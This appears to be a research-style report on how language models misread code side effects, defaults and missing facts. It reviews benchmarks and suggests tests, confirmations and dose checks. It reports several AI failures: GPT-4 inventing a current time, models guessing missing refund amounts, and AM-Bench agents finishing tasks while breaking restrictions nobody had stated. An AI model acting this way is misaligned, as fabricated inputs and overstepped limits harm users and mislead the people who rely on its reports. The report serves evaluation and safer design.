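A model that misjudges what a function does can save, delete or charge something by accident. Misleading names make this more likely, even when the model can see the code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names in a piece of code with names from unrelated code, and four older models' accuracy at picking the right description of the code fell from 93–99% to 52–79%. It is less clear how often such mistakes lead to unwanted changes, because most tests of generated code check only what a function returns.

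### A price preview that saves orders

Both functions below return a number, but the second, from the shop example at the start of the report, also saves an order.

```python
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 1.2

def calculate_total(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart.items)
    database.save_order(cart, total)
    return total
```

`add_tax` changes nothing and always gives the same result for the same price. Programmers call such a function *pure*, and a program can safely call it any number of times. The name `calculate_total` suggests another pure function, so a model that goes by the name might write this preview:

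```python
def preview(cart):
    if calculate_total(cart) == 0:
        return "Your basket is empty"
    return f"Total: ${calculate_total(cart):.2f}"
```

The code calls `calculate_total` once to check for an empty basket and again to display the price. For a basket worth $30, the page correctly shows "Total: $30.00", but the shop now has two orders that nobody placed. If 100 customers look at the preview without buying anything, the shop has 200 of these orders. A test that checks only the text on the page would pass.

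Overlooking a side effect is a missing-fact error if the model saw only the function's name, and an overridden-fact error if it also saw the body. A coding agent that has access to the function's file but never opens it also makes a missing-fact error, but it could have found the fact without asking the developer.

Generated code often has to call functions defined elsewhere in a project. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 popular Java and Python projects in which more than 70% of functions depended on other code.

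### A payment that goes through twice

A side effect can also turn a sensible precaution into a mistake. Programs often repeat a request if no reply arrives in time, because networks are unreliable. A model might add the same precaution to a payment:

```python
def charge_customer(customer, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return payments.charge(customer, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
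            pass
```

Suppose a customer owes $40:

1. The program asks the payment service to charge $40.
2. The service charges the card, but its reply arrives too late.
3. The program treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again.
4. The service treats this as a new payment and charges another $40.

The customer has now paid $80. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time, so the payment may already have gone through. The same loop would be harmless if it fetched a product's price, because reading a price twice changes nothing.

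Many payment services let a program attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each payment. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the result of the first one and doesn't charge the card again. The program has to create the key before the retry loop starts, because a new key for each attempt would allow two charges.

The double charge is an overridden-fact error if the model had documentation stating that repeated requests without a key create new payments. It is a missing-fact error if the model had only the name `payments.charge`, though the word "charge" is still a good reason to check before repeating the request.

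### Optional settings and guessed values

The preview and the payment both went wrong because of what happens inside a function. A call can also go wrong because of the values the model passes or omits.

Many functions have optional parameters, which take a default value if the caller doesn't supply one. Suppose a hotel's booking software contains this function:

```python
def cancel_booking(booking_id, email_customer=True):
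    ...
```

A receptionist has entered the same booking twice and asks a model to remove the duplicate. The model runs `cancel_booking(812)`, which removes it but also emails the guest to say their booking is cancelled. The guest, who still has a valid booking, might then make other plans.

The function's first line shows the default, so a model that had this line in its input but didn't use it made an overridden-fact error. If the input included only calls such as `cancel_booking(571)` from elsewhere in the project, the model had no information about the email, and the error would be a missing-fact error.

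Such defaults are hard to predict from experience with similar functions. In the data-analysis library pandas, `to_csv` replaces an existing file of the same name unless the program specifies otherwise. But `to_sql`, which writes the same data to a database, stops with an error by default if the table already exists.

A required parameter creates a different problem, because the call fails unless the model supplies a value. Suppose a `refund` function needs an order number and an amount. A shop worker writes, "Refund order 812, the mug arrived broken." The order also included a coffee machine, but the model refunds the full $160.

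The model guessed a missing fact if it couldn't see the price of the mug, or overrode a fact it had if the order details were in the conversation. Software that checks the call would accept it either way, because 160 is a valid amount.

### When `len` means `print`

An experiment from 2023 tested what models do when code explicitly changes the meaning of a familiar name. Python has a built-in function `len`, which returns the length of something, and another called `print`, which displays it. Python also lets a program swap the two names:

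```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` returns the length of its input and `len` displays text, so the correct way to finish the function is `len(print(x))`. The usual code, `print(len(x))`, would display the text and then crash. The swap also moves a side effect, displaying text, to `len`, which normally has none.

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) built 1,000 such problems from functions on GitHub by swapping two built-in names in each. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the usual code and to the correct code. Every model they tested this way, including versions of GPT-3, gave the usual code a higher probability every time. In some model families, this bias was stronger in the larger models.

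The researchers couldn't get these probabilities from chat models, so they showed the models both versions and asked which was correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10–18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct 50% of the time. Weak knowledge alone is unlikely to explain scores this far below chance, which suggest that the models applied the usual meanings. These are overridden-fact errors because the swap was in the prompt.

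Newer models that don't reason before answering have done no better. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, which scored 1.65%, and GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 2.80%. Asking them to work step by step raised GPT-4o mini's score to 1.90% and GPT-4.1 nano's to 14.35%.

But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. The 2023 result is therefore mainly of historical interest for reasoning models, although it may still apply to small models that answer immediately. Real programs also rarely swap `len` and `print`. Misleading function names are a more common problem.

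### Names that give the wrong idea

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines programs by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro that ran without crashing but gave wrong results. It attributes 20 failures, 15 of them by Gemini, to a misleading *function signature*, the line that gives a function's name and parameters.

In one task, the description required removing every element that occurs more than once, but the function was named `remove_duplicates`. For the list `[1, 2, 2, 3]`, the description requires `[1, 3]`. Gemini followed the name and kept one copy of each repeated element, which gives `[1, 2, 3]`. This was an overridden-fact error because the description stated the rule.

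To check the cause, Chen and colleagues renamed the function to `removeALLElementsOccurMoreThanOnce`, and Gemini's new program passed all the tests. This is good evidence that the signature mattered, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the misleading name, because the new name also repeats the instruction. A neutral name such as `process_list` would have been a better comparison.

Misleading signatures were a minor cause of failure overall. Chen and colleagues attributed about seven times as many failures, 143, to confusing wording in the task descriptions.

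Shen and colleagues tested the effects of missing and misleading names separately. They gave the models a piece of code and two descriptions, one of that code and one of an unrelated program. They then changed the names in the code without changing what it did. They used neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1` in one version and names from the unrelated program in another.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
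|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could usually work out what the code did without helpful names. With misleading names, they chose the wrong description for 21% to 27% of the programs. The code was otherwise the same, so these were overridden-fact errors.

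Misleading names also made the models worse at completing half-written functions. The share of correct programs fell from 88.2% to 73.2% for GPT-4o mini and from 62.2% to 40.9% for Llama 3 70B.

Shen and colleagues also asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when the surrounding code made the answer clear. Giving that variable a misleading name had no clear effect, changing accuracy by less than three percentage points in either direction. They conclude that names matter less when the answer is easy to find in the code. But they changed only one name here and all the suitable local names in the main experiments, which could explain part of the difference.

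The shop example resembles this last experiment, because only one name is misleading and the call to `database.save_order` is visible. A model that can see the body of `calculate_total` may therefore notice the side effect more often than the main results suggest. The models tested are also all old. Shen and colleagues note that misleading cues in code can also give human programmers a false first impression.

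### Using tools when information is missing

Models increasingly call functions, for example to send a message or book a room. In a *tool call*, the model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it, and other software runs the function. The model usually receives a short description of each tool and its parameters, but not the code, so it normally lacks information about any side effect that the description doesn't mention.

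*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) tested models in a simulated phone with 34 tools and 1,032 tasks. GPT-4o played the user. Some tasks depended on stored settings. For example, if the user asked the model to send a message while mobile service was off, the model had to turn on service first. If low-battery mode was also on, the model had to turn that off before turning on service.

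In other tasks, the user's first message was ambiguous or incomplete, and the model had to ask for more information. Lu and colleagues made a third group of tasks impossible by removing a tool the model needed. In one, the model had to work out a time difference but had no way to get the current time. GPT-4 invented a time and used it in the calculation, so it scored zero.

The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a model's actions matched the required steps.

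| Model | Depends on settings | Incomplete first message | Necessary tool removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 74.7 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.5 | 67.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 68.6 | 33.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 66.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.5 | 37.3 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 | 7.9 | 76.8 |

Most of the stronger models did worst when a tool was missing. Mistral 7B got the highest score on those tasks, but only because it rarely managed to call a tool. A test that rewards models for not acting therefore also has to check that they act when they should.

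On tasks that depended on settings, GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus scored lower than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models often sent several calls at once, even when one call had to finish before another could work.

ToolSandbox also has a built-in default. A model gets full marks for the message task only if it switches on mobile service, which the user didn't ask for. Most users would want this, but someone abroad may have switched the service off to avoid roaming charges. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover mandatory confirmation before an action, one of the remedies in the next section.

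### Missing parameters in the Berkeley leaderboard

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* describes a widely used benchmark of function calling that also tests whether models refrain from making calls when they should and keep track of stored data over several steps. Its missing-parameter tasks are close to a paired test because they take a complete task and remove a value that a function needs, such as the number of shares to buy. The model should ask for the value, which the user supplies in the next message. The benchmark's software checks the stored data as well as the calls.

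The missing-function tasks are similar, except that a tool is unavailable until later in the conversation. Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, a benchmark results page, lists these scores from April 2026. They appear to be success rates, although some of the page's column headings are unclear.

| Model | Complete task | Missing function | Missing parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60% | 52% | 29% |
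| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 58.5% | 47.5% | 35% |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 56% | 47.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 43% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47% | 14% | 28% |

When a parameter was missing, AgenticQwen-30B-A3B completed about half as many tasks as before, and each of the other models completed about 40% fewer. All but one of the models did better with a missing function than with a missing parameter, possibly because a model can check its list of tools to see that a function is missing but can easily make up a plausible value for a missing parameter.

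A model could fail by guessing, by asking the wrong question, or by asking the right one and then making a mistake later in the task, so the drop doesn't measure how often the models guessed. The models are also open-weight, and several are small, so their scores don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do.

GLM-4.6 scored 68.0% on the multi-step tasks overall and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 44.9% in April 2026, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL*. These tasks make up 30% of the leaderboard's overall score. If the four kinds of multi-step task have equal weight, those with missing parameters make up only 7.5%, so a model can rank highly and still guess missing values.

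### Why ordinary tests overlook side effects

The swapped names and misleading descriptions test whether a model understands code, and the missing-parameter tasks test whether it asks for a value. None of these experiments measures how often a model triggers an unwanted side effect hidden in a function that looks harmless.

Many coding tests couldn't detect such a change. Miceli Barone and colleagues trained models to find inputs for which two similar programs behave differently. They treated two programs as equivalent if, for every input, both gave the same output or both ran forever. By that definition, `calculate_total` is equivalent to a version without the line that saves the order, because both return the same total. The previous section's method for detecting semantic collapse also compares outputs, so it would miss the change too.

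Checking stored data helps only if the check covers unwanted changes as well as required ones. In the ToolSandbox example, one requirement is that the phone's database contains a message with the right number and text. As Lu and colleagues describe this requirement, a model could still meet it after sending the message twice. They can also specify events that must not happen, but they mainly do this for impossible tasks.

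A direct test could use two copies of the shop's code that differ only in whether `calculate_total` saves an order. Researchers would ask a model to add the price preview to each copy, then open each preview once and count the orders in the database. The count should be zero for both. They could then repeat the test with the function's body hidden, and again with the name changed to `save_order_and_return_total`. If the model's preview created orders only when the body was hidden, the model would have lacked information it needed. If the preview also created orders when the body was visible, but stopped doing so once the name changed, the model would have relied on the name rather than the code.

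## How can silent defaults be detected and prevented?

A model should ask the user when a wrong assumption is likely and would be harmful, state its assumption when the risk is smaller, and stay silent only when the risk is negligible. Models ask less often than they should under this rule, and many of their questions don't ask about the fact that determines the answer. Questions also don't help when a model fails to use a fact it already has, so checks outside the model are needed to catch those errors.

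### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual assumption is wrong for this user, and a wrong answer causes 100 units of harm. Asking a question takes 1 unit of the user's time and always gets the missing fact. If the model states its assumption instead, 80% of the users for whom it is wrong will notice.

- **Silence:** 0.10 × 100 = 10
- **Stating the assumption:** 0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2
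- **Asking:** 1

The ranking changes as the assumption becomes safer:

| Chance that the assumption is wrong | Silence | Stating it | Asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 1 | Ask |
| 3% | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | State it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | State it |

With these harm values, asking the user does less expected harm than stating the assumption when the chance of error is above 5%, and less than staying silent when it is above 1%. When the chance is 1 in 1,000, asking does ten times as much expected harm as staying silent.

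The table doesn't count the effort of reading a stated assumption. If reading it adds 0.1 units of loss, then stating an assumption that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 has an expected loss of 0.12, slightly more than the 0.1 for leaving it unstated. This is why users wouldn't want a paracetamol answer to begin by stating the assumption that the child can swallow.

The 80% is the least certain number, because users can't correct an assumption about something they don't know. Someone with undiagnosed kidney disease won't object to "if your kidneys are healthy". If no user catches the mistake, stating the assumption is no better than leaving it unstated. When there are only two or three likely cases, a model can avoid this problem by answering for each one.

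Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general version of the rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best reply after the user answers − expected result of the best reply now

In the 10% example, the best reply without asking has an expected loss of 2, and a reply after asking has a loss of 0. Asking therefore reduces the reply's expected loss by 2, which is more than the penalty of 1 for asking. A question has no value if its answer can't change the reply. One of their examples is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is probably more useful than asking about the food.

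### A paired test for each field

A paired test shows whether a model uses a decisive fact. These three tests use examples from earlier sections:

| Field | First version | Second version | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The tenant's flat is in Leeds | The flat is in Los Angeles | From 10 days after both sides agree on the amount to 21 days after the move |
| Medicine | The patient weighs 10 kg | The patient weighs 70 kg | From 150 mg of paracetamol by mouth to 1,000 mg |
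| Programming | The project's settings name London | The settings name Tokyo | A 9 am reminder on 1 July moves from 08:00 to 00:00 Coordinated Universal Time |

The model passes only if it answers both versions correctly. If it answers "21 days" for both cities, it has not used the location. If it gives the right answer for Los Angeles and an invented number for Leeds, it probably lacks information about English law.

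Each test also needs a version that omits the decisive fact, to check whether the model responds with a question about it. Another version should change something irrelevant, such as the tenant's first name. If the deadline in the answer changes then too, the model's answers are unstable, and a different deadline for Leeds than for Los Angeles is weak evidence that the model took the location into account.

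To score a clarifying question, the tester should answer it truthfully and then grade the model's next reply. "Where is the flat?" leads to the right deadline, but "How long did you live there?" doesn't. The costs above can serve as penalties:

| Reply | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, or one that correctly covers the user's case | 0 |
| Clarifying question | 1, plus the penalty for the reply that follows |
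| Wrong answer that states the false assumption | 20 |
| Wrong answer that doesn't state it | 100 |

Asking for a fact the user has already given incurs a penalty of 1 and gains nothing. The share of test requests that lack a decisive fact should match real use, because a test in which half the requests lack one will favour models that always ask.

A language model can write the versions with missing facts. Wen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to remove details from researchers' questions, then asked GPT-4o to tell the results from vague questions that people had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. The two researchers who checked the benchmark questions by hand still revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% to hide technical terms properly.

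### When agreement is misleading

Asking a model the same question ten times can show that its answer is unreliable. If a section number is made up, it will probably differ between responses. This fits the test of Los Angeles, London and Sydney law, in which repeated responses were more reliable. Every prompt in that test named the city.

Asking the same question repeatedly catches fewer errors when the prompt omits the city because, as in semantic collapse, the model can make the same assumption each time. Suppose a model assumes California 98% of the time and always gives the correct Californian deadline of 21 days when it does. If it is asked ten times, all ten answers will be "21 days" in about 82% of tests (0.98¹⁰), and all ten will be wrong for the tenant in Leeds.

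*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in agents that use software tools. It took 48 tasks, made the goal, background information or restrictions ambiguous or missing, and ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and *harness*, the software that manages the model's context and tools. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain data, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% with full instructions. But none of the runs with a missing restriction counted as a success, because every agent that finished had also broken that restriction.

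The researchers deliberately gave the agents tools that broke the restrictions, and an agent can't knowingly follow a rule that nobody has mentioned. The 0% success rate therefore doesn't mean that agents always break unstated rules in ordinary work. Still, someone who saw three completed runs would have had no sign of a problem.

A better check is to vary the missing fact. Before answering the tenant, software could add "in Leeds", "in Los Angeles" and "in Sydney" to copies of the question and compare the answers. If the answers give different deadlines, the location matters, and the reply should request it or state which place is assumed. This takes several extra runs, and someone has to decide which facts to vary. It also fails if the model doesn't use the added location.

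Wen and colleagues suggest that agents' search terms could also reveal when a question is missing information. When they removed details from a question, more of the search terms came from neither the question nor the documents the agents had found. They didn't test this as a warning system.

### How often do models ask?

Models rarely ask for missing details unless the prompt encourages them to, and encouragement doesn't always work. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of software problems, giving coding agents either the full report or a summary without most of its details. Some prompts simply allowed questions, and others said that questions were critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary and how often it asked needlessly about a full report.

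| Model | Missed, questions allowed | Needless, questions allowed | Missed, strongly encouraged | Needless, strongly encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

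The same instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better at deciding when to ask, while Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen never asked. An operator who adds "ask if anything is unclear" to a system prompt therefore has to test it with the model in use. The researchers looked for questions only in the first three turns, so they would have missed any that came later.

Newer agents also ask few clarifying questions. In *AM-Bench*, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of underspecified runs with three of the four harnesses and in 26.6% with the other. The harness affected this rate more than the model did. Not every run needed a question, because agents could sometimes find missing background information themselves.

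Giving a model more background information can make it less likely to ask for clarification. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to ambiguous questions, average accuracy rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages contained facts about the subject but not about what the user meant. Similarly, in the dosing benchmark, label information made most models worse at noticing that a question was incomplete.

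### Do they ask about the decisive fact?

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that were each missing exactly one fact, along with a list of possible questions. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. It should ask how many she had at first.

The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of the school maths problems. The best scores were only about 50% on logic puzzles and 47% on planning problems, which involve more facts and rules. Most of these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

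Models that could solve a problem with all the facts didn't necessarily ask a good question when some were missing. When Li and colleagues kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with all the facts, its accuracy at choosing the question barely changed. A simple search program that worked backwards through up to ten steps found the right question 99.8% of the time, so the task was possible.

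A question is much less useful than the earlier rule assumes if it misses the decisive fact. In the 10% example, suppose the question gets that fact only half the time, and the model otherwise silently makes its usual assumption. The expected loss is then 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, three times the loss from stating the assumption. Asking is better than stating the assumption only if the question gets the decisive fact more than 90% of the time.

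Models also miss important facts in larger projects. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had six models question simulated users who wanted a game, a small app or a website. The share of questions that clarified at least one real requirement ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged across the models, the share was 45% with expert users, 21% with users who changed their minds and 18% with vague users.

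GPT-5.6 Sol asked the least productive questions, but its final lists of requirements matched the users' needs most closely, scoring 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1, while Gemini scored 0.36. A model that asks questions but doesn't use the answers can turn a missing-fact error into an overridden-fact error.

### How much do questions improve the answers?

In *Ambig-SWE*, the researchers also required the agents to ask about the shortened reports, and every model solved significantly more problems than without questions. The largest relative improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. (The paper is inconsistent about Claude Sonnet 4's success rate after asking, which is about 42% in one passage but about 62% according to another set of results.)

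GPT-4o simulated the user and had the full report, so its answers were more reliable than many real users' would be. It could also give the agents the names of the files to change, which someone reporting a fault might not know.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on finished software. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each program from the original vague request, from a list of requirements it wrote without asking questions, or from a list it wrote after asking questions.

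| Project | Vague request | Requirements without asking | Requirements after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing down the requirements helped even when nobody answered a question. It would also give a real user a list of assumptions to correct before the work starts.

The further gain from asking may be overestimated, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed the full requirements from several sources, including grading criteria and test cases. A simulated user who answers from those requirements could reveal what the model's answer will be graded on.

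Asking questions helps less if agents don't ask about the kind of fact that is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of asking. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result under full instructions. The success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. These estimates assume that the user's reply would give the agent all the missing information it needed.

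### The cost of asking too much

*HumanEvalComm* (2024) rewrote 164 short programming tasks to make them ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. GPT-3.5 replied without code, which counted as asking a question, in only 14% of cases. An agent built from the same model wrote a program, considered whether to ask anything, and revised the program after getting answers. It asked in 73% of cases, and the share of altered tasks solved rose from 31% to 40%. However, the paper also shows that a system that asks more can do worse on clear requests.

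On the original tasks, which needed no clarification, the agent's score fell from 66% to 27%. Much of that drop comes from the scoring, which graded the first reply and counted a question as a failure. A real user could answer "no, that's everything" and still get a working program, so under the earlier rule such a question should carry a penalty of 1, not 100.

Repeated questions take more of the user's time. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped asking after two or three rounds with expert users but continued for about 14 or 15 with vague users, even though few of those questions clarified anything. A real user might leave long before that many rounds.

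A model can ask fewer questions by looking for the answers first. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about what the program should do. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some whose answers were in the code.

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions. They hid details of image descriptions from the model and rewarded it for recovering them. If it recovered two of three equally important details, it scored 0.67. Some of the simulated users lost patience and stopped answering, so the model had to ask the most useful questions first.

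The researchers then tested the trained model with 76 people in 456 sessions. People using it got images significantly closer to the target images than people using the untrained model, with fewer questions and in less time. This shows that training can make questions more efficient for real users. It doesn't show that the same method would work for legal or medical advice, because people can see when a picture is wrong but can't tell that a deadline is wrong just by looking at it.

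### Checks outside the model

Forms and software checks don't depend on the model noticing a problem. They differ in which errors they can prevent:

| Control | Missing fact | Overridden fact |
|---|---|---|
| Required field for place, age or weight | Supplies the fact | Doesn't make the model use it |
| Dose-range check | Works only if the software has the facts | Catches doses outside the range |
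| Contract checklist | Shows that a term is absent | Can catch a clause that conflicts with the chosen law |
| Tool with no risky default | Makes the model choose, but it may guess | Stops it from skipping the setting, not from choosing wrongly |
| Confirmation before an action | Lets the user correct a guess | Lets the user spot a mistake |

A required field has to collect the right fact. For the deposit question, the form should require the property's location rather than the user's, since a student in Leeds might be asking about a flat in Edinburgh, where Scottish rules apply. The answer should be more specific than "United Kingdom".

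Checking a drug dose can require more than the patient's age and weight. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes an Iranian hospital system that checks newborns' doses of antibiotics and epilepsy drugs using age, weight, diagnosis, kidney function and how many weeks the pregnancy lasted.

People can fill in a field wrongly. If the parent of the 10 kg child enters the weight in pounds and the software reads it as 22 kg, the 15 mg/kg rule gives 330 mg, more than twice the right dose. A dose check that uses the same weight will approve it. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes a hospital system that compares a child's new weight with growth curves to check that the change is plausible. The system also checks whether the child's other prescriptions are still suitable after the weight changes.

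### Fixed rules can be wrong too

A dose-range check can catch a model overriding a patient's recorded weight because it uses that weight to calculate the dose limit. If the form gives a weight of 10 kg and the model suggests 1,000 mg of paracetamol, the software calculates a limit of 150 mg and blocks the answer. The check also needs a lower limit, or it will accept a dose that is too low, such as 15 mg.

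Swedish pharmacies already use a system of this kind to check electronic prescriptions. *Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients* (Abdulkadir, Wettermark and Hammar, 2023) found that high doses caused 30.3% of the system's alerts for children up to 12, more than any other problem. The alerts mark potential problems, so this figure doesn't show how many of the doses were wrong.

Fixed rules can also assume the patient is an adult. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* warns that the commercial rule collections available at the time focused on adults and were underdeveloped for children. If a hospital added such rules to a chatbot, both systems could make the same assumption.

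Rules can also leave gaps. A German system for ordering intravenous nutrition for children had alerts for several kinds of overdose, but none for too much calcium through a vein in the arm or leg. It had been in use for more than four years before researchers studied it, according to *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*. The first version of another set of alert rules, described in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*, covered 150 drugs. Users may mistake the lack of a warning for approval when the system doesn't cover the drug.

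Doctors can override the Chinese system's warnings. This is useful when a rule doesn't fit the patient, but it also lets doctors dismiss correct warnings.

Another option is to let ordinary software calculate the dose, so that the model only collects the facts and explains the result. Higi, Käser and colleagues (2021) present such a tool for children's medicine in *Description of a clinical decision support tool with integrated dose calculator*. They point out that calculating each child's dose individually makes errors more likely. A calculator removes arithmetic mistakes, but it still needs the correct weight and dosing rule.

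Contracts need a checklist because software can't reduce most clauses to a number. For the sale from Stuttgart to Lyon, the list could ask:

1. Which law does the contract name, and in which clause?
2. Are the buyer and seller in different countries that have joined the UN sales convention?
3. If so, does the contract exclude the convention?
4. Does any clause, such as a recital of consideration, depend on another country's law?

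The first question should require the exact words of the clause, so that a reviewer can compare them with the contract. A lawyer should check the last answer, because a model that added an unnecessary clause may also generate a justification for it.

### Safer tools and useful confirmations

Developers can remove some risky defaults by changing the tools they give a model. The hotel's `cancel_booking` function emailed the guest unless told otherwise. This version has no default:

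```python
def cancel_booking(booking_id, *, email_customer):
    ...
```

The star requires the caller to name the setting, and Python rejects a call that leaves it out. But the model can still guess `email_customer=True` instead of asking.

Giving the model less to guess is often safer. The shop could have one function that calculates a price and another that places an order. Its refund function could take the damaged item as input and look up the price, so the model never has to supply an amount. If an agent must not open certain files, the software should block access to them, because the *AM-Bench* results suggest that agents will use forbidden tools when nobody has told them not to.

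A confirmation step should describe the effect of an action in words the user can check. A receptionist can't tell from "Run `cancel_booking(812)`?" that the guest will be emailed, but could stop the email if the prompt were "Cancel the duplicate booking and email the guest that it is cancelled?" For the broken mug, the message should read "Refund $160 for the mug and the coffee machine?"

Confirmations only help if people read them. Suppose 2% of a shop's refunds are wrong, and each mistake costs $100. Without confirmation, the average loss is $2 per refund. If each confirmation takes 30 cents' worth of a worker's time and catches 80% of mistakes, the average loss falls to $0.70, made up of $0.30 for time and $0.40 for missed mistakes. If workers click "yes" out of habit and catch only 10%, the loss is $0.30 + $1.80 = $2.10, slightly worse than with no confirmation. A shop should save confirmations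 for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and let the model look up prices without asking.
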